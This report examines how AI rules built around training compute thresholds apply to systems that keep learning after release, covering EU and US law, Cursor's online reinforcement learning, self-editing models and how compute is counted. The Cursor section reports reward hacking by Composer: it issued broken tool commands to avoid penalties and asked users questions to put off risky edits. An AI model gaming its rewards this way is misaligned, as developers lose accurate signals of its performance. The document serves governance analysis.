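# Governing AI systems that keep learning after release

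## Why rules attach to the training run

Most rules for advanced AI attach to the training run, the long and costly computation in which a developer produces a model before releasing it to the public. The size of the run often determines which duties the developer has. These rules are based on the assumption that a model stops learning once it reaches its users. Computer scientists have spent years trying to build models that keep learning from the work people give them, a property called continual learning. If they succeed and such systems spread, regulators will need to know what their rules about training runs still cover.

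### How developers make and release a model

A model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in a fixed structure. The weights hold whatever the model has learned, and training sets them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as a repeated process of running a large amount of data through the model and adjusting the weights to fit the data better. Most of this happens in pre-training, an enormous first run on broad data that gives the model its general knowledge. Smaller rounds of fine-tuning follow, in which the developer adapts the model to particular tasks and, partly through human ratings of its answers, teaches it which requests to refuse. According to Heim and Koessler, fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the computation used in pre-training.

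Inference happens after training, each time someone types a request and the model produces an answer, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, quotes an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, a trillion times the 3 × 10^11 needed for a single inference. But a popular model answers so many requests that, over its life, inference can use several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more computation than training. Training takes place over a limited period inside one closed system, usually a supercomputer, while copies of the finished model can run on separate machines for as long as people use it.

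Between training and use comes a step that is easy to miss. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) sets out the present sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The developer trains the model, stops changing the weights, tests the frozen result and releases it. Later the developer gathers feedback, trains a new version, tests that one and swaps it for the old. So nobody outside the company talks to a model while it is learning. (Outsiders take some of this on trust, since developers disclose little about how often they update.)

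*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute evaluates models before release by agreement with their developers. The institute's findings stay useful because the model is frozen, and developers are meant to release the same model that was tested.

### The two numbers

Regulators need a way to pick out the few models that deserve scrutiny. The usual way is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties begin. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Pistillo and colleagues compare the FLOP count of a training run to the distance a car has travelled. The car's speed corresponds to the number of operations a chip can perform per second, which is often confused with the FLOP count.

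The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51* still has that threshold in the text of the law as of 27 July 2026. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion.

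Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set a US reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. Companies above it had to tell the government about their current and planned training, how they secured the model weights, and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025).

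Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. A thousand of these chips would take about a year to reach the European figure of 10^25, and ten thousand would take about a year to reach the American figure of 10^26. Renting newer chips for the final run would have cost about $7 million for the European figure and $70 million for the American one, at a 2024 price that Heim and Koessler acknowledge was optimistic.

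Neither threshold concerns inference. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, calls current practice "a governance of training" and thinks it made sense while a few large laboratories ran a few very long computations. One clause of the American order tied training to a physical site. For models that foreign customers trained on American cloud services, it combined the 10^26 figure with a description of machines in a single datacenter, joined by a fast network (Federal Register, 2023).

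American policy has since moved away from counting operations, but it still focuses on the model before release. Executive Order 14409 of 2026 uses a classified benchmarking process to identify the models it covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order encourages companies to give the government 30 days of access before public release and rules out any licensing requirement, as Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports. This approach still depends on a frozen model, because 30 days of access before release doesn't establish how a system will behave after it changes.

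### Danger and visibility

Regulators attach rules to the training run partly because more computation tends to make a more dangerous model, and partly because a big computation is hard to hide. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the power to restrain advanced AI, lists these as separate conditions for a compute threshold to work: advanced models must need large, monitored clusters of chips (visibility), and models trained below the threshold must stay harmless (danger).

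The claim that models trained with more computation are more dangerous rests on three relationships. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls as its training computation grows, a pattern described by scaling laws. Lower error tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability tends to go with greater risk, because people can misuse a stronger model for worse things and will also rely on it more. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds but still call training computation a very crude proxy for risk, since none of these relationships is exact. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Small specialised models for biology or chemistry may be dangerous despite using little training computation, as Pistillo and colleagues warn, and improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in computation. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act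 Documents*, a recital of the European law (an explanatory passage that precedes the articles) describes training computation as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Both papers on thresholds therefore recommend using training computation as a first filter, followed by tests of the model itself.

Heim and Koessler argue that a developer who reduces its training run to stay below the compute threshold gets a weaker model, so evading the rules also removes much of the danger. This argument, too, holds only if the computation before release determines what the model can do. A developer whose model keeps learning after release could stop below the threshold and let customers' use supply the rest of the training.

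The other attractions of the training run concern visibility:

- Anyone with the model's specifications or the hardware records can calculate the computation cheaply.
- Developers can estimate it before they start, because a run on tens of thousands of chips needs a plan and a budget.
- Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they could check a customer's total without seeing its data or its design.
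- The expense leaves only a handful of well-funded firms to watch, and spares universities and small companies the paperwork.

Regulators do not yet have much of this visibility. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that existing regimes rely on developers' self-reported figures, which no government has an independent technical means of checking. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats the verification of undeclared training runs as an unsolved challenge. A regulator comparing oversight of learning after release with oversight of training runs should therefore not assume that the latter is complete.

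The argument from timing relies on claims about both visibility and danger. A training run comes before any harm to the public, so its visibility lets a government that hears of it early insist on good security before there are any weights to steal. But early warning is enough only if the danger is already present by the end of that run and nothing dangerous enters the model later.

Learning after release would weaken both the danger claim and the visibility claim. The danger claim would suffer because the FLOP figure describes only what went into the model before release, while the model keeps gaining abilities afterwards. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, expects such proxies to become less reliable for this reason, and adds that if models develop according to how each person uses them, there will be at least as many models as users. Heim and Koessler had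 already written in 2024 that pre-training might come to matter less for a model's final abilities, though they expected any such shift to be gradual. The visibility claim would suffer because the learning might happen in small amounts, in many places, mixed in with ordinary use, and without a budget or starting date that anyone could report.

Learning after release can make the original FLOP figure outdated and can also hide changes from regulators, but either problem can occur without the other. A developer that hosts every copy of its model could log every change to the weights and show the logs to a regulator, and the figure would still be outdated. Learning on a customer's own computer might go unnoticed and produce nothing worse than a preference for a certain style of code. Replacing the outdated figure would not help regulators see what a model has learned, nor would better monitoring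 tell them which changes are dangerous.

### A coding assistant, January to July

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant. Suppose evaluators test it in January. It refuses to write malware, gives limited, well-hedged help with known security flaws, and writes secure code by default. It passes, and the developer releases it.

From then on the assistant learns from its users. Each time a programmer accepts a suggestion, rejects one or corrects a mistake, its weights change slightly. Some users are security researchers who legitimately discuss how attackers exploit flaws, and the assistant learns from what they say. Other users object when it refuses a request. Most have an honest reason, such as testing their own employer's defences, so the assistant learns that giving way after an objection usually satisfies the user. By July it has learned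 more about breaking into computers and refuses less often than it did in January, even though nobody attacked it and nobody at the company decided to make it more dangerous.

In July, the regulator's file still holds a FLOP figure, a test report and a product name from January, all describing a system that no longer exists. Under the present sequence, a change this large would come from a decision to train a new version, which evaluators could then examine. A system that keeps learning can change this much without a new version. European law lets the Commission classify a model as a systemic risk based on its abilities, regardless of its FLOP figure, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but someone has to notice the change first.

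The case is a thought experiment, and the Initiative offers no measurements of how fast a real assistant would drift. A developer could also slow the drift by making each correction count for less, but the product would then learn less.

The assistant could also have changed its behaviour without changing its weights, by keeping notes on past conversations and looking them up. That is also learning after release, in the broad sense of any lasting change that comes from use. But harmful notes are easier to fix, because an operator can delete them, whereas nobody yet knows a reliable way to remove a single harmful lesson from the weights.

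### What would change for hardware and for oversight

At present, a government worried about training can concentrate on the largest clusters and mostly leave the rest alone. If weights change wherever a model runs, a dangerous ability might form on any machine that serves users, and there are far more of these machines than large clusters. *The Closing Window* discusses a similar difficulty, in which a developer spreads one big training run over many small clusters. One remedy it considers is to monitor smaller clusters, which would make tracking more difficult and more intrusive. Whether learning after release calls for such drastic monitoring depends on how much computation it needs and how much ability it adds.

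There is little early evidence on how much computing power a model needs to change itself. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment from November 2026 in which a freely downloadable model edited its own weights on a single graphics chip within a few hours. The best edit raised its accuracy on a set of maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves, and The Rio Times found no independent replication. The experiment suggests that changing weights need not take a supercomputer, but it is little evidence of whether a model could gain a dangerous ability with so little computing power.

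The other question is whether training would stop being visible, which depends largely on where the learning takes place. Wilf-Townsend sketches two arrangements. AI companies might go on hosting the models and keep a separate set of weights for each customer, or the individual versions might be stored on customers' own machines. A hosting company would have records to hand over, though constant monitoring of individual versions would raise privacy concerns. On private machines there may be no records, and most of the people in control would lack the skill to test their models.

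Both questions depend on learning after release becoming common, which has not happened yet. Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025 that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model able to update itself through everyday use, and he allowed that "Continual learning may never happen." The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative likewise wrote in January 2026 that continual learning had not arrived at scale for the most advanced models. In October 2026 Google published a method, described in Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, that gives a model scheduled offline periods in which it moves what it picked up during use into its weights. The method is a research result, and a developer that adopted it could still freeze and test the model after each offline period, before users saw it again.

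## Telling whether and how a system learns after release

A company can truthfully say that its product learns from its users whether the product keeps notes about each customer or the company retrains the model on all users' work several times a day. A regulator has to tell these apart because retraining replaces the model that was tested, while keeping notes leaves it unchanged.

The first thing to check is that something lasts. A chatbot that remembers a name from ten minutes ago has only reread the conversation, and the name is gone when the user starts a new one. If something does carry over, three questions describe the system:

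- Where does the system store the change? It may sit in external memory (notes or documents that the system can look up), in an adapter (a small set of added weights that the operator trains while the main weights stay fixed), or in the main weights.
- Whose use feeds the change? It could be one user, one customer such as a company with many employees, or everyone.
- How often does the system change? Some systems change with each task, some every few hours, and some only when the developer releases a new version.

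Where a system stores what it learns determines what an operator must do to undo a bad lesson: delete a note, remove an adapter, or go back to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved earlier. Whose use the system learns from determines how many versions exist and how far one person's influence reaches. If every user has separate weights, a bad lesson stays with one user, but a million users may mean a million models to examine. If the operator pools everyone's use, there is only one model to examine, but *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, by the podcast host Dwarkesh, raises the danger that a malicious user might plant something in it that reaches everybody. How often the system changes limits how long anyone has to test a version before the next one replaces it.

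### Notes that the model looks up

External memory is the simplest arrangement. While the model works, the software around it saves notes, such as a customer's preferred style or the outcome of last week's task, in a file or database. When a new session begins, the software inserts the notes that seem relevant before the user's request. The model reads both as one piece of text and answers with the same weights. Dwarkesh describes the plainest version, in which an AI system writes text files from one session to the next.

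A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Each note takes up part of this window, and the model has to process the note again with every request.

A system that learns after release usually stores what it learns as notes in external memory, learns from one user or customer, and changes with each task. But an operator could let all customers share the same notes, and a false or harmful note would then reach everyone even though the weights hadn't changed. A developer's assurance that the weights are frozen therefore doesn't show that the system still behaves as it did when evaluators tested it.

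### Retraining on what users do

The best-documented released models that learn from use are in Cursor, Anysphere's code editor. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept it with one key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and every acceptance or rejection provides feedback. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how the company uses this feedback to update the model's weights.

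The method is reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes rewarded actions more likely. In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the average reward for showing it is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. This is positive only when *p* exceeds 25%, so a model trained to maximize reward will show a suggestion only when its chance of being accepted is above that threshold. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and possible jumps to other places in the code.

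This kind of training needs new data after every update, because the calculation Cursor uses to work out how to adjust the weights is valid only for suggestions from the current model. Cursor therefore has to release each new checkpoint to users to collect the data for the next update. In September 2025, one round took 1.5 to 2 hours. Under this method, release is a step within training, which contradicts the assumption behind rules built around a finished training run.

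Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Assuming the same amount of coding, users therefore accepted about 1% more suggestions than before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement seems to have come from leaving out suggestions that programmers would have rejected.

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar method for Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands on instruction, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues). Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from people's work with the current checkpoint and converts their reactions into rewards. It uses these rewards to adjust all the model's weights, runs automatic tests on the new version, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor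 can release several checkpoints in a day. In the post, Cursor doesn't say how many checkpoints pass the tests or how often it actually releases one.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users at the same time. The retrained model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, and Cursor measured them itself.

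Two faults that Jackson and colleagues report are more instructive. Both are examples of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developer wanted:

- Cursor originally threw out examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures.
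- Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. The share of responses with edits began to fall, Cursor noticed this through monitoring, and it changed the reward.

Nobody at Cursor intended either habit, and both developed in a model that people were using. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain with real users than in simulated tests, because people who want working code will complain. That is plausible for broken code, but complaints offer less protection when users like the result, as with the imaginary coding assistant that learned to give way when people objected to a refusal.

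On the three questions, Composer stores its changes in the main weights, learns from users collectively, and can change every few hours. Cursor still follows the old sequence of training, freezing, testing and releasing the model, but the sequence now takes five hours and Cursor uses its own tests. If an outside evaluator needed two weeks, Cursor might have replaced the model dozens of times before the evaluation was finished. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would change the answer about whose use feeds the model.

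A company can also retrain a large model this way without having built one itself. Composer 2 and 2.5 build on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

### Learning on one problem, or from self-written lessons

In test-time training, a system changes a model's weights while the model works on a task. TTT-Discover, a method from January 2026, does this to find one excellent solution to a single hard problem in a field such as mathematics or programming. The model proposes solutions, a program scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to favour the better solutions before the model tries again.

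Such a system counts as learning after release if the operator keeps the adjusted weights or merges them into the model that everyone uses. If the operator keeps only the solution and discards the adjusted weights, the next user gets the original model. The computation is the same in both cases, so a regulator has to ask separately what happens to the weights.

Another group of methods lets a language model write its own training data. One example, according to The Rio Times's summary, is SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues published in June 2025. A separate algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to fit that data, as in ordinary training, so the model affects what it learns but doesn't set any weight itself.

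Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested such lessons with a related system called Synapse. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that they invented 41 scenarios of elections, tournaments and disasters set between 2030 and 2035, so that the answers could not have been in any model's original training data. A second language model turned the events into news articles, questions, and examples of right and wrong answers, and the researchers trained existing models on these. Google's Gemma 3 then answered 79.07% of the questions correctly, compared with 53.73% with a competing method. The figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 were 73.67% and 63.32%.

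The retrained models were sometimes worse at exact numbers, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane, and an ordinary database search still worked better for those. The researchers therefore favour combining retraining with search. They haven't tested whether Synapse can keep up with real news.

Neither SEAL nor Synapse has to learn from users. An operator could feed either one official documents once a month or customers' conversations every night, and only the conversations would make what the system learns depend on how people use it. A regulator therefore can't classify a product by the name of its method and has to ask what material the operator feeds it.

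### Models that edit their own weights

All the weight changes described so far came from a training algorithm. In November 2026, two research groups reported language models that edited weights directly, much as a programmer edits code, and a third group followed up on their idea using a very small model.

Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT published the earliest of these results in a blog post on 2 November. *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The MIT group asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at maths without training it. GPT-6 traced the small model's failures to a single pattern in its internal signals and removed that pattern from two layers, which changed 0.016% of the weights. The small model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Ling and colleagues also tested the edited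 model and got 49.5%.

The edit fixed a specific fault that made the small model repeat itself endlessly and never finish an answer. The Rio Times reports that GPT-6 could not improve Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely has that fault. So the experiment is better evidence that a strong model can find and fix a defect than that it can add new abilities. It also involved one model editing another.

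*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that The Rio Times covered, in which a version of Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights edited itself. In each session the model received its graded answers to practice maths problems and a workspace where it could write code to read and change its weights. It could run itself up to 20 times, for instance to compare its answers with and without an edit. The workspace blocked all training algorithms. Before submission, the researchers' software tested the edit on problems that the session couldn't use, and the model then decided whether to submit or withdraw it.

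Fan and colleagues report eight sessions of this kind. The model withdrew in five of them, three times because it had found no edit worth keeping and twice after the final check. They measured the three submitted edits on 490 problems that no session had seen:

| Session | What the edit changed | Accuracy (original model: 57.2%) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One setting in 7 layers | 57.8% | 0.5, within the range of chance |
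| 2 | One pattern in the last layer's output | 61.3% | 4.0 |
| 8 | One setting in 48 layers | 63.8% | 6.6 |

Much of the benefit again seems to come from finishing more answers. Fan and colleagues stopped every answer at 16,384 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong. The original model reached that limit on 33.6% of its answers, and the model from session 8 reached it on 26.1%. This 7.5-point drop is close to the gain in accuracy, which suggests that the edit helped the model finish within the limit on problems it could already solve.

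The gains also do not accumulate. Every session began with the original weights, so session 8 did not build on session 2. Fan and colleagues write that over the eight sessions the model in use "only gets better", but this depended on the order in which the sessions happened to run. Each submitted edit replaced the one before, and the final check compared the new edit only with the original model. If the edit from session 2 had come after the one from session 8, the accuracy of the model in use would have dropped from 63.8% to 61.3%.

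Ling and colleagues did let edits build on each other. They used the same 0.8-billion-weight model that GPT-6 had edited, and after each successful edit the changed model proposed the next. A fixed program tested every proposal on practice questions and kept those that raised the score. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the best run raised the model's score from 11.8% to 62.2%, and on MATH500 the best run raised it from 7.0% to 32.2%. One improved model differed from the original in only 16 numbers. Ordinary runs gained much less. The runs that the researchers had chosen beforehand improved by an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH500, and most runs made little progress when they continued.

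The small model showed almost no understanding of its edits. When the program listed the layers in order, 62% of the edits went to the first layer on the list. The explanation the model gave for one successful edit was "The cost of one chair is $11", copied from one of its own answers to a practice question. Ling and colleagues then replaced the model with a program that proposed random edits. The best result from random edits on GSM8K was 32.8%, against 31.9% for self-editing under the same conditions. On MATH500, random edits did worse than self-editing, even with more attempts.

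The two studies seem to conflict on how large a model must be to improve its own weights. Fan and colleagues found that their smaller versions, with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights, all failed, and concluded that the ability emerges only in larger models. Ling and colleagues, however, improved a model smaller than any of these. The results differ largely because Fan's models judged for themselves which edits to keep, while in Ling's experiment an outside program did. A system can therefore improve its own weights without understanding them, provided something reliable tests each change and throws out the bad ones. A regulator who comes across a self-editing system should ask what does that testing.

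In both studies, the models learned in laboratory sessions from practice questions that researchers supplied. The method would count as learning after release, in the sense relevant here, only if it learned from users' work and put the edited weights back into service.

### Why developers keep released models fixed

A neural network keeps all its skills in the same weights. Training on new material adjusts those weights to improve the new answers, but does not correct for damage to skills that the material doesn't exercise. After enough training, the network may do well on the new task and badly on old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it is one of the main reasons developers freeze a model before releasing it. The network can also lose restraints that the developer trained in, such as refusing certain requests.

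Training on the old data together with the new prevents forgetting, but for a large model it comes close to repeating the original training, and sometimes the old data no longer exist. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) examines the problem using five years of maintenance data from the German manufacturer Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. Models had to learn each new configuration while the earlier ones stayed in operation, and the machines produced too much data to store it all. Methods designed for continual learning predicted maintenance needs better than simple fine-tuning or a separate model for each configuration, and reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% relative to the alternatives. So forgetting is manageable in some narrow industrial tasks, where an engineer can list everything the model is supposed to remember, but nobody has such a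 list for a general-purpose chatbot.

Google's sleep method, which uses scheduled offline periods, is designed to reduce forgetting in language models. During an offline period, the model activates small groups of unused weights and moves recent lessons into them, so that it doesn't overwrite older ones. It then generates practice examples that mix knowledge from different fields and trains on the best of them. Search Engine Journal reports that when Google's researchers taught a model one unfamiliar language after another, ordinary fine-tuning made it forget the earlier languages, while the model with offline periods lost almost nothing. Learning a few languages in sequence is a much easier test than years of work for millions of people. But if the result holds at a larger scale, it would weaken one of the main technical reasons for freezing models.

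Cursor manages without solving the general problem because it tests every checkpoint for lost abilities before release and has to protect only one kind of skill.

### Where the known cases fall

Classifying the documented systems by the three questions gives the following picture.

| System | Where it stores the change | Whose use feeds it | How often it changes | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
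| Notes between sessions | External memory | Usually one user or customer | Each task | In use |
| Cursor Tab | Main weights | All users together | Every 1.5 to 2 hours (2025) | Released |
| Cursor Composer | Main weights | All users together | As often as every five hours | Released |
| TTT-Discover | Weights, which the operator may discard | Whoever sets the problem | Each task | Research |
| SEAL and Synapse | Weights | Depends on the documents supplied | Whenever the operator trains | Research |
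| Self-editing (Fan and colleagues) | Main weights | Nobody's; practice problems | Each session | Research |
| Google's sleep method | Newly activated weights | Depends on what the operator supplies | Each offline period | Research |

None of these cases is a released general-purpose model whose weights change through everyday use, so none contradicts Wilf-Townsend's observation of December 2025. Cursor's models come closest, but they are specialised for programming, and the company runs the updates. A rule that covered only models that change themselves would not apply to Cursor's models, even though their weights can change several times a day.

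### Simple tests of learning

An outsider can find out a good deal without seeing inside a system. The basic method is to teach it something that it could not have known, and then find out where the knowledge went:

1. Invent a fact, for example the name of a fictional village's mayor. As with the invented elections in the Synapse experiment, the model can't have met it in training.
2. Tell the system the fact in one session, close the session, and ask about it in a new one. A correct answer means that something lasted.
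3. Clear the system's stored memory and ask again. If the answer disappears, it was in the notes. If it survives, the fact has reached an adapter or the main weights, or the operator hasn't really deleted the notes.
4. Ask from a colleague's account, and then from the account of a stranger at another organisation. This shows whether the system shares what it learned.
5. Repeat the questions the next day and after the next announced version, since many updates take time to appear.

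A failure to recall the fact is much weaker evidence than a success. Cursor's method averages over billions of tokens and rewards kinds of behaviour, so one mention of a mayor would leave no detectable trace even while the model was learning. To detect this sort of learning, a tester needs to run a fixed set of tasks at intervals and record how often the system refuses, asks questions or stays silent, as well as whether its answers are right. Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits would have shown up in such a record.

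Scores also vary by chance. When Ling and colleagues had the same unedited model answer the same 128 questions again, its score shifted by a few percentage points because its answers are partly random. A tester has to measure that variation, by repeating the questions several times on one day, before attributing a difference between January and July scores to learning. Even a real difference may have another cause, such as a change in the hidden instructions that a developer places before every conversation.

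Comparing weight fingerprints avoids the problem of chance. A fingerprint is a short code that a standard program calculates from all of a model's weights. The tester calculates it at the time of evaluation and again later, then compares the two codes. If even one weight has changed, the codes will almost certainly differ, so the comparison would reveal the edit of 16 numbers in Ling's experiment as surely as a complete retraining.

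Comparing fingerprints can show that weights changed, but not whether the change matters. A match covers only the files used to calculate the fingerprint, so the tester must also fingerprint any adapter and inspect the external memory. The comparison also requires access to the weights. Anyone can check a model whose weights are public, but for a hosted model a regulator has to rely on the developer or on technical means of verification.

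The two kinds of test work best together. If the fingerprints match but the system still recalls the invented mayor, the knowledge must be stored outside the weights. If the fingerprints differ but the behaviour looks the same, the regulator knows the January test report describes an earlier model and can ask the developer what changed.

### Whether general-purpose models will follow

Dwarkesh argues that AI systems will need to learn by changing their weights. He imagines a series of students who have never played the saxophone. Each tries for one session, then writes notes for the next, who reads all the notes before picking up the instrument. He argues that no set of notes, however long the series, will let a beginner play well at the first attempt, because at some point the experience has to get into the brain. He thinks that much of what people learn at work is like this, and that AI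 systems limited to notes will not do whole jobs as well as humans.

The argument is an analogy, and it is strongest for skills that people can't put into words. Much office work relies on facts that people can write down, such as who approves an invoice or how a client wants a report laid out. Notes may be enough for these facts. The Synapse result gives this view some support, since searching a database beat retraining when exact numbers mattered. Models also start out knowing far more than any beginner, and *Are we in a continual learning overhang* puts the knowledge in their weights at more than a person could acquire in several lifetimes. Operators can also read and delete notes, which makes notes attractive to anyone who must answer for what the system does.

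Developers may adopt learning after release as much for commercial reasons as for technical ones. If models improve through use, Dwarkesh expects developers to release their best models sooner, because each month of internal testing would put them a month of experience behind competitors. He cites Anthropic's Mythos, which he says the company used internally from February 2026 and released to the public in June. He also expects customers to become reluctant to switch providers, since a new provider's model would not have learned their business, and developers to offer discounts to customers who let models train on their work. These changes would make learning after release more profitable and leave less time for testing before release.

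He expects large organisations to get their own continually updated weights before individuals do, because a separate copy of a model is cheap to run only when it handles thousands of requests at once. He concedes that pooling what many separate copies have learned into one main model may be harder, but he believes developers will solve that too.

Dwarkesh gives no date for any of this. Fan and colleagues see their self-editing model as an early step towards systems that improve for as long as they are in use, while Ling and colleagues, after a similar experiment, stress that the gains came mostly from search and selection. A regulator can't plan around a date on this evidence. But Cursor already retrains frequently on users' work, and extending that practice to a general-purpose model would not depend on any of the research methods succeeding.

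## Counting the computation of a system that keeps training

A developer that retrained a general-purpose model every few hours, as Cursor does with its coding models, would keep adding to the computation used to train it. Anyone applying a compute threshold would need to know how large the additions are and which of them the law counts. Their size is easy to estimate, but working out which ones count is harder because most drafters of the counting rules had a single training run in mind.

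### Six operations per weight per token

When a language model reads or writes a token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass uses about 2 FLOP per weight. Inference requires little more than that. In training, a program also compares the model's prediction with the right answer, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how the error depends on the signals at each layer and on each weight. Each of these two calculations uses about as much computation as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds about 4 FLOP per weight. Training on a token therefore uses about 6 FLOP per weight, roughly three times as much as inference.

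The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the estimate as a formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training computation can be estimated as C ≈ 6PD, where C is the computation in FLOP, P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion weights trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so P should count only those active weights. Training an adapter takes closer to 4 FLOP per weight per token than 6, because the program doesn't have to calculate updates for the main weights.

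Developers may instead estimate computation from hardware use, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' top speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. For example, 200,000 chip-hours at 50% of a top speed of 300 trillion operations a second come to about 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. But if the same chips run the system for customers and train it on those interactions, the formula counts both uses, and only the operator's records can separate them.

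### An invented chatbot

A hypothetical chatbot has 100 billion active weights and handles 10^12 tokens a day. Its developer trains it on a tenth of those tokens, or 10^11 a day. Training on one token takes 6 × 10^11 FLOP, so the daily training takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The total passes 10^23 FLOP in under two days and 10^25, the European threshold for systemic risk, in about 167 days.

These figures leave out computation before release. If the developer had used 9 × 10^24 FLOP for the original training, just under the European threshold, the chatbot would cross that threshold 17 days after release.

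### What the European rules count

Whether those 17 days of learning count depends partly on whether the updated chatbot is still the same model. In section 2.2 of the guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its lifecycle, which starts with the large pre-training run and includes whatever the developer later does to the model, before or after release. The chatbot's developer could therefore not treat its July weights as a new model and restart the count. A developer that expects to stay below the 10^25 threshold must keep monitoring its computation throughout the lifecycle. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

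The general rule in the Annex to the guidelines is to count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", and in particular any that directly contributes to changing the weights. That would include compute used for learning after release. But the Commission takes this rule from a recital of the AI Act that refers to activities meant to improve the model "prior to deployment", so a developer could argue that the count stops at release.

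The argument is weak for a company that, like Cursor, trains every checkpoint before deploying it. It is stronger for a model whose weights change while it answers people. The Commission's instruction to keep monitoring throughout the lifecycle suggests that the Commission would reject the argument in both cases, but its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

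The Annex is most specific about synthetic data, meaning data that a model generates for use in training. If the data are not public, the developer must count the forward passes that produced them, including those for examples it threw away. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts all 100. The Commission lets developers leave out several other costs:

- generating synthetic data that anyone can access
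- tests and red-teaming that serve only to diagnose the model
- experiments whose only benefit is what the staff learned from them
- training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning
- training a larger "parent" model whose outputs the smaller model imitates.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, criticises such omissions in an article co-written with Google DeepMind policy staff. The quality of a reward model largely determines what a system learns through reinforcement, so a count that excludes the reward model's training leaves out important computation. A developer whose system learns from users might use a lot of computation to train a model that interprets their reactions, and none of it would appear in the developer's European total.

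The formula also fails for systems that change without a training algorithm. When Fan and colleagues had a model edit its own weights by writing code, there was no backward pass, and 6 × P × D gives zero. The forward passes the model used to find and compare edits would probably still count under the Commission's general rule. The tests in Ling's experiment would probably count too, because they determined which edits were kept and so were not purely diagnostic. Notes in external memory add at most the computation used to write them, however much they change the system's behaviour.

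The Act assumes that developers can tell before training ends whether they will cross the threshold. But the computation a system uses to learn after release depends on how many people use it, which developers often mispredict.

### When another company does the training

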